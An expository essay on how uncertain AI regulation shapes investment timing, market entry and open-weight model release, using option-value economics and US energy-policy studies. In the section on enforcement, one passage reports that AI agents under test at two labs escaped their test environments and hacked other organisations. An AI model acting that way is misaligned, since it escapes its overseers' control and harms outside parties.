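# How anticipated but unsettled AI rules shape investment, entry and open model release

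## What an unsettled AI rule is and which decisions it touches

An unsettled AI rule is one that companies expect but whose adoption, content, date or enforcement is still uncertain. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the European Union a new AI model that could work with text, images, audio and video. The company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU*.

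Governments often announce AI rules years before anyone knows what the rules will require. Part of the reason is what the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is in may write useless rules, and one that waits may let serious harm happen. Many act early and fill in the details later, and developers and investors have to make decisions in the meantime.

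The largest example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties get stricter as the use gets more dangerous, an approach that *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes as risk-based. The Act bans a few practices. The heaviest duties short of a ban, including risk management and technical documentation, apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Separate duties apply to the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the bans have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose duties since August 2025, while most high-risk duties start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028.

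### Four things that can be unknown

Sometimes nobody knows whether a rule will be adopted. In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judges unsafe, and would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relied on a Reuters report for the terms. A competing House draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June, would suspend state laws for three years. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections by a wide margin, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation "now looks much more likely". The president can still veto a bill, though, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity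 for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push any bill towards light regulation. A developer planning a 2027 release cannot yet know whether Congress will write a blocking power into law.

A rule can also be enacted while its content, or whom it binds, remains unsettled. Legislators wrote the AI Act's high-risk duties in general terms and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The Commission has yet to adopt those standards, according to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are also still a draft, published in May 2026. The final version is due by August 2027, about four months before most of the duties start. Researchers face similar uncertainty. The Act exempts research, but the position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions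 Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the exemption fits research practice badly enough to expose researchers to duties and liability, and that the doubt may discourage them, especially those at companies, from publishing models and other artifacts.

The date a rule takes effect can also be unsettled. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a floating date instead. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, with final cut-off dates in case they never were. The old deadline stayed in law for the next eight months, so firms faced both a fixed deadline and a proposed one they could not date precisely. Parliament and the member states' governments eventually made the cut-off dates the start dates.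 Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts the amendment's entry into force at 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

Colorado changed both the start date and the content of its AI law. The governor signed a broad law in May 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026, and the state later delayed it to June 2026. The state then repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect but after companies had had two years to prepare for it, and replaced it with one that takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The new law drops the category of high-risk systems and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Even the 2027 date could slip because of a court challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*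 (2026).

Enforcement can remain uncertain even after a rule's text and dates are fixed. The Commission has had the power to investigate and fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. That summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations, and in October the Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December formal proceedings looked possible that month or in January,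 with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The two companies therefore still can't know whether a laboratory accident counts as a breach.

### Uncertainty is not the same as strictness

Stringency is how much a rule costs or forbids once its content is known. Policy uncertainty is the spread of rules that might still come. Suppose a small company wants to sell software for screening job applicants. If it knows that compliance will cost €200,000 a year, it faces a fairly strict rule and no uncertainty. If it instead sees an even chance of no rule and of a rule costing €400,000 a year, expected stringency is the same, because the expected cost (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their odds) is still €200,000. But uncertainty is greater, because the actual cost will be €200,000 above or below the expected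 cost.

Real announcements rarely work like that. The company starts with no AI rule and no compliance cost. When the government announces a plan, the company faces an even chance of paying nothing or €400,000, so its expected cost rises to €200,000 at the same time as the uncertainty appears. If it then shelves the product, either change could be the reason, and the same is true of a fall in venture funding across an industry. Certainty may not bring the product back either. If legislators choose the expensive version, the uncertainty disappears but the cost is double what the company had expected.

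The way legislators write AI law further links a rule's uncertainty to its strictness. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues trace the uncertainty to lawmakers' use of broad principles, which help the law survive changes in technology but which somebody must then turn into properties an engineer can test. A demanding law of this kind needs a lot of translation, and until that is done nobody knows exactly how demanding it is. They argue that lawmakers cannot remove all of this uncertainty in advance and, within reason, should not try, because regulators and firms learn what a requirement can sensibly mean by arguing over it in practice. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't weigh the value of that learning against what firms lose while they wait. For a small firm, uncertainty and cost are hard to separate anyway. Without a legal department, it has to pay an outsider or use the founder's time to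 find out what the rule requires, in addition to the cost of complying.

Separating the effects of stringency and unpredictability requires a case in which only one of them changes. Meta's decision looks like such a case. The dispute was over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Britain has a nearly identical law, yet Meta planned to launch there, and a Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer to interpret the rules. This suggests that predictability mattered, but the account comes from Meta itself, and Meta may also have expected a milder interpretation from the British regulator, which would be a difference in stringency.

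### Investing, entering, publishing

Unsettled rules affect three kinds of decision. One is investment, especially irreversible investment, meaning money a firm cannot recover if it drops the project. A training run is an extreme case, because the firm cannot recover what it spent on electricity and chip time even if rules prohibit selling the resulting model. A data centre is less extreme because its owner can resell the chips, but it needs a site, which exposes it to local restrictions. Voters passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres in November 2026, and Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US capacity.

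Entry is the decision to found a firm or to start selling in another country. An entrant can withdraw, but it loses what it spent on lawyers, translation and sales staff. Firms that never start file no accounts and raise no money, so researchers have to infer their absence from counts of the firms that did start.

The decision to publish a model's weights is specific to AI. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model responds to its input. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, and afterwards they hold what the model has learned and can be stored in a file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts weights at the centre of the debate over openness because whoever has them can reuse, modify and adapt the model.

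Most commercial developers keep the file to themselves. A customer sends a request over the internet to the developer's servers and pays for the reply, and the weights never leave. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the training process, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name. (Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself.)

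The difference matters for regulation because a developer that hosts its model can still monitor and limit its use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), and the new owner can retrain the model, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer knowing. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

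Publishing a model's weights before the rules are known limits how the developer can respond to them later. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, for instance, began to apply to certain existing systems on 2 December 2026. A company that hosts its model can add a watermark on its own servers, and every customer gets it the same day. A company that published its weights the year before can issue a new version, but it can't make anyone install it, and users can remove marking that was built into the weights.

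One company's decision to release a model openly also affects whether others can enter the market. Tse and colleagues list lower barriers to entry among the benefits of open weights, since a small firm can build on a capable model without paying to train one. It can also run the model on its own premises, which matters for sensitive data. The benefit is more limited for the largest models, which take a lot of computing power to run. Still, when Meta kept its model out of the EU, it said that European companies would be unable to use it even though the licence was open. A start-up in Lyon could thus lose access to a model it needs because another company was unsure about the rules.

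### The claim about uncertainty

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), published in April 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, defines regulatory uncertainty as a lack of clarity about what the rules are or how authorities will apply them, and calls it "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". Vinals Musquera and Brennen were criticizing President Trump's late-2025 executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, which they argued could itself create the uncertainty that puts firms off. A stronger version of the claim is that uncertainty, more than the rules, deters small developers in particular and so moves activity to incumbents (established firms with revenue and compliance staff) or to other countries. The essay supports only part of this. It argues that small firms suffer most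 and that large ones can absorb costs and change course more easily, but it also says that firms of both sizes suffer, and it doesn't argue that activity moves abroad.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen find that studies of regulation disagree with one another, while studies of uncertainty nearly all point the same way. That consistency does not establish their claim that uncertainty has the larger effect. A strict rule could do great harm in some industries and good in others, producing mixed findings, and still matter more to a given start-up than uncertainty does. They acknowledge other difficulties, including that regulations rarely change in isolation, which makes cause hard to establish, and that only the start-ups that survive get studied. Their most direct evidence comes from medical devices, where the first device in a new category spends about a third longer in US approval than later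 ones, and the delay shrinks when the regulator issues objective guidance. This shows that clarity speeds up approval under a rule that stays in place, but approval time is only indirect evidence about the decision to found a company.

Several findings would count against the claim that uncertainty about AI rules makes firms hold back. The rule itself would be the more likely cause if firms kept holding back after it had settled, or if a clear, strict rule reduced investment as much as a vague, mild one. If firms rushed to build or release before a rule arrived, that would show that an unsettled rule can also speed activity up. If small developers cut back no more than large ones, the claim that uncertainty favors incumbents would fail. And if companies left Europe for the United States, uncertainty would not easily explain the move, because the Senate bill and Colorado's two laws leave US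 rules unsettled too.

The size of the AI boom looks like another, weaker objection, because the largest companies account for most AI capital spending, and under the claim these are the firms expected to cope with unsettled rules. Analysts expected that spending to stay robust in 2027 even after the midterms had raised the odds of new rules, according to Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

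## Why firms may wait, and when they hurry instead

Even a firm that is indifferent to risk can have good reason to delay a project it expects to be profitable, if it cannot get its money back and will know more later. The value of postponing the decision is called the option value of waiting. The name comes from finance, where an option is a right to buy something later at a set price. A firm that has not yet started a project holds a similar right, and uses it up by starting.

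### A start-up with one decision to make

Suppose a start-up can spend 10 now (in units of, say, €100,000) to build a tool for screening job applicants. The government will publish a rule for such tools in a year. Under a lenient rule the product will be worth 16, meaning the value today of everything it will ever earn. Under a strict rule it will be worth only 6, because compliance will cost so much. The start-up thinks the two are equally likely. It cannot recover any of the 10, which will go to salaries, lawyers and computing time.

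If the start-up invests now, it pays 10 for a product worth 11 on average (halfway between 16 and 6). The project's net present value, which is what it is worth minus what it costs, is therefore 1, so by the usual test the start-up should go ahead.

But the firm could also wait for the rule. If the rule is strict, the firm drops the project and loses nothing. If the rule is lenient, it spends 10 on something worth 16 and gains 6. An even chance of gaining 6 is worth 3 in a year, or 3 ÷ 1.1 = 2.73 today if money earns 10% a year. Investing now is profitable, but waiting is worth nearly three times as much.

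If the government instead announces today a middling rule under which the product will certainly be worth 11, the uncertainty disappears but the average stays the same. Investing now still yields 1, while waiting yields the same 1 a year later, worth 0.91 today. The start-up therefore invests at once. The expected burden is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone causes the delay in the first.

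| What the start-up expects | Invest now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient or strict rule, equally likely (16 or 6) | 1 | 2.73 |
| Middling rule for certain (11) | 1 | 0.91 |
| Lenient rule for certain (16) | 6 | 5.45 |
| Strict rule for certain (6) | −4 | 0 |

In the last row, uncertainty deters the start-up less than the strict rule does. If the start-up knows the strict rule is coming, it never builds the product. If it doesn't know, there is an even chance that the product appears a year late. So in this example uncertainty does more damage than a moderate rule and less than a strict one, unless the start-up runs out of money while it waits.

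Investing now and waiting are worth the same, 4.8 each, when the chance of the strict rule is 12%. At any higher chance, the start-up does better to wait, even if investing now has an expected profit of nearly half its outlay. A rule that most people think unlikely could therefore delay a project, provided that the matter will be settled soon and the opportunity will still be there afterwards.

### Why the bad outcome counts for more

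Waiting is worth 1.73 more than investing now. If the rule turns out strict, a start-up that has already invested has paid 10 for something worth 6, a loss of 4. At even odds, waiting avoids an average loss of 2. If the rule turns out lenient, a start-up that waited makes the same gain a year later. At even odds, the delay reduces the average value of that gain from 3 to 2.73, a cost of 0.27. The net gain from waiting is therefore 2 − 0.27 = 1.73.

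In a working paper, Bernanke (1980) turned this comparison into a general rule, showing that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will soon prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the start-up, that means comparing 0.27 with half of 4. The published version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983), contains what economists now call the "bad news principle". For a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the bad news might be. How good the good news might be doesn't matter, because a firm that waits can still benefit from it, whereas a firm that has invested can't escape bad news.

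Bernanke treats the cost of delay as given, but in the start-up's case a year's delay costs more when the product would be worth more. The good outcome therefore matters a little, though the bad outcome matters far more. The start-up would invest at once if the product were worth about 9.5 under the strict rule instead of 6. Improving only the good outcome would have the same effect if the product's worth under the lenient rule rose from 16 to 54.

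A government that wants firms to stop waiting achieves much more by limiting the worst rule they can imagine than by promising a generous one. Anything else that reduces the loss under a bad rule has the same effect. The start-up would also invest at once if it could recover 9.5 of its 10 by selling what it had built, and a large firm that could move the engineers and data to another product would lose less than 4.

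The principle also implies that rules affecting only highly profitable firms need not delay investment. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, models a firm whose possible profit moves up or down a step each period. The firm should enter the market once the project would be profitable even if profits could never rise above their current level. A regulation that cuts profits only above that level makes the project less valuable but doesn't change when the firm should enter. Panteghini and Scarpa (2001), in *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments under Different Regulatory Regimes*, found a similar result when they compared a plain price cap with one that tightens when profits pass a certain level. Firms make the same investment choices under both, because the tighter cap reduces the value of investing and the value of waiting by the same amount.

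This seems too strong for AI, where it would mean that a law covering only firms above some large size shouldn't affect when a small firm enters, however unclear the law is. Maoz's firm enters on profits that could already sustain it, while AI start-ups often spend for years before making any profit, entirely in the hope of good news. Venture investors accept many failures because a few companies do extremely well. If a rule might prevent those few successes, investors could decide that no start-up is worth funding, and the timing of entry would no longer matter.

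There is some evidence that people reason as the principle describes. An experiment reported in *Investment under Uncertainty* asked students and professional traders to choose between investing today and investing later, when they couldn't recover their costs and the uncertainty cleared over time. Their decisions broadly fitted the theory. Founders have a harder problem than the participants did, because nobody can tell them the odds of a strict rule.

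### How far above its cost a project must be

The start-up's uncertainty ends after a year. Much of the theory concerns a different situation, in which the uncertainty never ends and the firm has to decide how good things must look before it acts. The standard treatment is a 1994 textbook by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A project costs I and is currently worth V, and V rises and falls at random, a little at a time. The firm should invest when V reaches a threshold, V*:

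V* = I × b / (b − 1)

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[ ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² ]

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is the volatility, or how much the project's value typically moves in a year as a share of that value. The payout rate, δ, is what the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project, also as a share of its value. For a software product, it would include the year's missed profits. When δ is above zero, b is greater than 1, so the threshold is higher than the cost. More volatility brings b closer to 1 and raises the threshold.

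Suppose the interest rate r and the payout rate δ are both 4%, so the terms with r − δ disappear. At 20% volatility, σ² is 0.04 and b is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth 2 times its cost. At 40% volatility, b is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Under the ordinary test, the firm would invest whenever the project was worth more than its cost.

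Firms have less reason to wait when delay costs them more. With volatility still at 20%, doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the value a project must reach to justify investing from 2 times its cost to about 1.4 times. A firm that loses a lot by being absent from a market should accept a much lower threshold. This may apply to AI, where markets have moved quickly.

### When the rule arrives in one piece

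The formula is a poor guide to a pending rule, though. In the model, news about the project arrives every day, so the firm waits for V to rise, not for a particular date. A rule usually goes months without news and then arrives as one text, which removes much of the reason for waiting. There is also no sensible value to use for σ. An oil company can estimate the volatility of oil from decades of prices, but a first AI law has no such history. And a first law for an unregulated product is more likely to lower its value than to raise it, whereas in the formula the news is evenly balanced around today's value.

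Stokey's model in *Wait-and-see* (2016) is closer to the real situation. A firm knows that the government will change the tax on its revenue on a certain date, and it knows the odds of each possible new rate. New projects keep arriving, and the firm can store both projects and cash. Stokey proved that the firm's best response always includes a pause in investment. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together. If the date is far off, the firm carries on as normal for a while before pausing. Once the new rate is known, the firm builds all its stored projects, causing a boom that is bigger if the rate turns out low.

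If uncertainty held firms back, investment should recover sharply once the rule is final, and some investment that seemed lost will turn out to have been delayed. There is less reason to expect a rebound if the rule itself deterred firms.

Stokey also found that firms still pause when the change could come at any time, as long as it isn't too unlikely to come soon. Bernanke similarly argued that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink in the near future doesn't affect the decision to invest, because the firm would learn nothing by waiting. A country where nobody expects the legislature to settle anything could therefore see less waiting than one with a bill close to a vote.

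Investors may pause even when every available choice would make money. Bernanke imagined an economy that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can buy energy-intensive machines, which do very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it lasts, or energy-saving machines, which do moderately well in either case. Idle money earns nothing, but investors still hold on to it for a while because they can't undo buying the wrong kind of machine. The differences in yield needn't be huge. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving each period and investors value income next period at 90% of the same income now. They stop investing if energy-saving machines yield less than about 82% of what energy-intensive ones would yield without a cartel, and energy-intensive machines under a cartel yield less than about 82% of what energy-saving ones do. When the cartel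 has lasted long enough to look permanent, they put all the money they have saved into energy-saving machines at once.

The start-up with the screening tool might be in that position if it had to choose between a cheap design and one with full records and human review, each profitable under a different rule. It might also pay extra for a design it could adapt later, a possibility Bernanke left for others to work out. Keeping the weights on its own servers similarly lets a model developer adapt later.

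Uncertainty about policy can also speed up investment, and how it does so depends on what the policy applies to. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, a working paper later published in the *Economic Journal* (1999), Hassett and Metcalf (1994) modelled tax rates as staying the same for years and then jumping, as they tend to do in practice. They found that uncertainty about prices raises the return firms demand and slows investment, as in the standard theory, while uncertainty about jumps in a tax credit for buying equipment has the opposite effect. A firm that qualifies for the credit today but may not tomorrow has a strong reason to buy now, and it keeps the benefit afterwards.

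Stokey's tax, by contrast, falls on the income from everything the firm owns, regardless of when the firm bought it, so buying early gives no protection. This difference probably matters more for AI rules than the fact that they arrive in jumps. A firm will hurry if acting early locks in today's treatment. If the new rule will apply to its product anyway, the firm does better to wait, like the start-up.

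### Rivals

The argument so far depends on nobody else being able to take the start-up's opportunity. Stokey states that her result requires the same condition. If several investors could use the same project immediately, they would compete to be first and nobody would wait.

The example shows how much a rival has to take. If the start-up expects to lose more than about 24% of the product's value by launching a year late, investing now is better. (At exactly that point a lenient rule leaves a product worth 12.2, a gain of 2.2, and an even chance of that in a year's time is worth 1 today.)

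The threat can also come from firms that would all prefer to wait. Suppose three start-ups could build the same screening tool, and the first to launch gets the whole market. If they all wait and the rule is lenient, each has a one-in-three chance of launching first, so each expects a third of 2.73, or 0.91, from waiting. Launching now is worth 1, so each has a reason to do it. Waiting would have been worth 2.73 to the three together, but the firm that launches early gets only 1. With two start-ups, each would expect 1.36 by waiting, so they could both hold back, but only if each trusted the other to do the same. If two launch at the same moment, they spend 20 between them on a market with an expected worth of 11.

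*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) presents a general model in which several firms choose their investments knowing that the others are doing the same. Competition reduces the value of waiting so much that firms invest at very nearly zero net present value, instead of holding out for a project worth two or three times its cost.

Even in a competitive market, uncertainty raises the price at which firms are willing to enter. Maoz discusses an earlier result by John Leahy (1993) about a market with an unlimited number of identical firms, all free to enter. Each firm enters at the same price as it would if it ignored the others. This follows from the bad news principle. When conditions are good, new firms come in and push the price down, but this removes only the best outcomes, which didn't affect the timing anyway. The two results are compatible because a firm in a crowded market gains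 almost nothing by waiting, but also gains almost nothing by entering, since it knows that others will follow.

An AI rule affects every seller in a market at once, so many similar start-ups might all wait. Firms hurry when only the first can get something, such as a long contract or the data that early customers provide. Where the first product of its kind waits longest for approval, as with the medical devices in the Brookings essay, a start-up might prefer to go second and let another company work out what the regulator wants.

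Rivals also limit how long it makes sense to wait. With no competition, the start-up would rather wait eleven years for the rule than invest now. That is unrealistic for a software company, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the opportunity is safe. If its product loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, a two-year wait is still slightly better than investing now (1.22 against 1), but a three-year wait is worse (0.63). Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will have taken more than six years from proposal to application. Few firms with active competitors would gain by waiting that long, so any waiting is more likely to cluster around the dates when firms expect to learn more about the rules.

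### Slow building, and things a firm learns only by trying

Long construction times can also make uncertainty a reason to invest sooner, as Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in an influential 1996 paper. According to the magazine CFO (2013), the paper began from the observation that an investment such as building a house to sell takes years. A builder who starts only when prices are high may finish after they have fallen. A builder who starts early has a house to sell if prices rise, and can stop if they collapse, losing only the money spent so far. Greater uncertainty raises the possible sale price without increasing the loss from abandoning the house.

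Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, quantified a similar idea for a firm, such as an electric utility, that must meet unpredictable demand. When new capacity takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the firm wait longer and then build more. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect on timing, and for plausible values the effect reverses, so the firm builds slightly earlier and adds slightly less capacity. Unlike a start-up, however, a utility faces a penalty if it runs short. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a version of the Bar-Ilan and Strange model and found that when the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it, while with short lags uncertainty only discourages investment.

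These models concern prices and demand, which rise and fall. A lenient rule is likely to last longer than a good price, so a firm that starts building after the announcement usually loses some time but keeps the opportunity. The more useful lesson for AI firms is that paying in stages reduces the advantage of waiting. Suppose that the screening tool takes a year to build, and that the start-up pays 1 at the beginning and the other 9 at the end, when it knows the rule. Starting now is worth 2.18, because the start-up can abandon the project under a strict rule and lose only 1. Waiting for the rule and then starting is worth 2.44. Waiting is still better, but by 0.26 instead of 1.73, and if the first payment is below about 0.5, starting now is better.

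So one would expect unsettled rules to delay the expensive and final steps of a project much more than the cheap early ones. Data centres take a long time to build, but staging may also soften the effect on them if their owners can stop partway. Staging protects long training runs less.

The theory of waiting also assumes that news arrives whatever the firm does, which is often untrue of research. A drug company, for example, learns whether a drug works only by running trials. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary 2026 draft by Crouzet and Eberly, models projects in which a firm discovers the cost of finishing only by investing, and can stop if the cost turns out too high. More uncertainty makes the firm more willing to start such projects. In the US data they use, from 1950 to 2024, spending on equipment and buildings falls substantially in recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise,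 while research spending stays steady or grows relative to the size of the private economy. This pattern fits their explanation, but they note that other economists have explained the steadiness of research spending differently, for instance by the cost of adjusting it.

An AI project involves both kinds of uncertainty. A developer can learn whether a model will be any good only by training it, which is a reason to go ahead. But it can mostly find out whether the model will be legal by following the news, which is a reason to wait. These opposing reasons make it hard to predict what a company with a promising but legally doubtful idea will do. It might train the model and delay the launch. If Deckenbrunnen and colleagues are right about vague requirements, though, a firm can learn some things about a rule only by trying to comply with it.

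Early investment may also give a firm a capability that lets it take better advantage of later opportunities in its industry. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* contrasts this option to grow, which can favor investing early, with the option to delay. In the example, the start-up should invest now if an early launch would also give it, under the lenient rule, a chance at a second product worth about 3.5 more than it costs today. That is a lot to expect from a sideline of a product that itself makes 6, but the founders of an AI company may well believe that their first product matters mostly for what it leads to.

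### Exempting products already on the market

Governments often soften a new rule by exempting products already on sale or giving them more time to comply. This is called grandfathering, and it can lead the start-up to hurry its launch instead of waiting.

Suppose the government says that the strict rule, if it comes, won't apply to tools launched before it takes effect. A start-up that invests now then has a product worth 16 whatever happens, and gains 6, while waiting is still worth 2.73. A partial exemption can also be enough. The start-up invests now if its product would be worth at least about 9.5 under the strict rule, so extra time to comply is enough if it recovers 3.5 of the 10 the start-up stands to lose. The start-up also does better by investing now if it thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the government will exempt existing products in full, so hints about an exemption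 may be enough to start a rush.

An unsettled rule can produce a burst of launches before its start date. Some of those launches would otherwise have happened later, so a slump may follow, and the burst alone could be mistaken for proof that the rule did no harm. Firms that hurry also build products before they know what the rule requires, so by the time it takes effect, the market is already full of the products it was meant to change.

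The AI Act includes an exemption of this type. Its high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This would be very valuable for a power station, which is rarely redesigned. But the maker of a screening tool probably wants to change the underlying model regularly, and it can't be sure what counts as a significant change. It could launch early to secure the exemption and then lose it with its first major update, or keep the exemption by leaving the tool unchanged while competitors improve theirs.

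## What unsettled energy policy did to investment

Power plants are the best-studied case of investment under unsettled rules, because they have most of the features that make waiting valuable. A plant is expensive, can't move and runs for decades. Its profits depend on pollution rules and subsidies, which US courts, Congress and new presidents often reverse. Researchers also have unusually good data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records emissions from almost every coal-fired unit in the country, and an unsettled rule often affects plants in only some states, so researchers can use plants in the other states as a comparison group.

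### Coal plants waiting for the courts

In May 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule for power plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already had to hand over one permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and the rule would require two from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, all on the edge of the covered area, asked a court to exclude them. Owners in those states had to wait until December 2008 to learn whether the rule would apply, while owners in the other covered states could be fairly sure that it would.

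An owner could prepare by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from a plant's exhaust, or by buying low-sulfur coal and extra permits. A scrubber is expensive to install and cheap to run, and the owner can't recover the installation cost. Low-sulfur coal and permits cost more each year, but the owner can stop buying them at any time. In *Waiting on the Courts*, Dorsey (2017) compared 1,161 coal units, mainly using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Among units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than units in other covered states. They seem to have burned cleaner coal instead, though the evidence for that is weaker.

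The court required Texas and Florida to comply and excluded Minnesota. In 2010, when roughly enough time had passed since the ruling to install a scrubber, units in Texas and Florida became more likely than others to add one. This is the rebound that Stokey's model predicts. Minnesota had only nine units left without scrubbers, and none added one in the next two years.

*Waiting for the Courts* (2019), the published version, estimates that the delay raised compliance costs by $124 million. The estimate was $252 million in the 2017 draft, so it depends heavily on the method. But waiting also saved Minnesota's plants $81 million on scrubbers they turned out not to need, according to the draft.

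The three states chose to sue, so their plants might have been unusual to begin with. But Dorsey found that these plants had responded to an earlier sulfur program much as other plants had, and that the pattern also held among companies with plants in both groups of states. A bigger difficulty is that the lawsuit made the future harder to predict and also reduced the chance that the rule would apply, which lowered expected stringency. In Dorsey's own model, the fall in scrubbers comes from that lower chance. Owners would have had less reason to buy scrubbers even if they could not have waited for the ruling.

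A later rule makes it easier to separate the effect of doubt about a rule from the effect of the rule itself. In 2012 the EPA issued the final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which most coal plants had to meet by 2016. Several states sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court told the agency to justify the rule better but left it in force. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) studies 310 coal generators whose owners sold power on the open market between 2006 and 2017. Of these, 93 were in states with similar rules of their own, which owners had little reason to doubt. The other 217 faced only the federal rule.

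The researchers used the first group to estimate what closing or complying costs when a rule is certain. They then inferred from the second group's behavior how likely its owners thought the federal rule was. The estimated probability was 100% in 2012, 42.8% in 2014 and almost 100% again in 2015. These estimates depend on a model that has to allow for cheap natural gas, which was making coal plants less profitable at the same time. Some owners reacted at once, before the rule applied, which is called an anticipation effect. At the start of 2012, owners newly reported plans to retire 8.6% of the generators facing the federal rule within four years, compared with 1.4% of other generators.

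Gowrisankaran and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned in 2012, instead of 2016, whether the government would enforce the rule. They kept the odds of enforcement the same, so only the uncertainty changed. Early certainty would have raised the generators' expected profits by $1.39 billion. In the same model, the generators would spend $42.3 billion on equipment and closures. Not all of that is due to the rule, because cheap gas would have closed some plants anyway, but the uncertainty still seems to have cost owners much less than the rule did.

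Early certainty would also have kept more coal plants open, and the extra pollution would have cost society between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. The researchers explain why with an example. A generator must decide whether to close before a court rules on a requirement to install $200 million of equipment. The court is equally likely to uphold the requirement or strike it down, so the equipment costs $100 million on average. If the generator expects to earn $150 million in future profits, staying open is worth $50 million on average, so it stays. If it had known the ruling, it would have closed half the time. A weaker generator that expects only $50 million in profits would lose $50 million on average by staying open, so it closes, although it would have survived half the time if it had known the ruling.

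Uncertainty helps keep strong plants open but pushes weak ones to close. Many coal plants were weak in these years, so settling the policy earlier would have saved some of them. Uncertainty doesn't always delay irreversible decisions such as closure, because a firm that can't afford to wait may close a plant before it learns that it could have kept it open.

### A subsidy that kept expiring

Wind farm owners have the opposite problem, because they hope the policy will last. Since 1992 the US government has given wind farms a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. A farm qualified if it was running before the credit expired. Congress first let the credit expire in 1999 and then kept renewing it for a year or two at a time, usually after it had lapsed. The renewals were retroactive, so there was no real gap in coverage between 1999 and 2006, but construction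 still collapsed each time the credit lapsed.

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that drops in wind investment came from doubt about whether the credit would return, though many people in the industry concluded that wind couldn't survive without it. Most wind farms need a long contract with a utility before a bank will lend to them. Suppose that wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. If the credit is certain, the developer can sell at 3 cents. If it is gone for good, the developer needs 5 cents, and a utility that values the power that highly will pay. But if renewal is uncertain, banks assume the credit won't return, so the developer still needs 5 cents, while the utility won't pay more than 3 because the credit might return and the developer would keep it. Both sides then put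 off signing a contract, even if the power is worth more than 5 cents to the utility.

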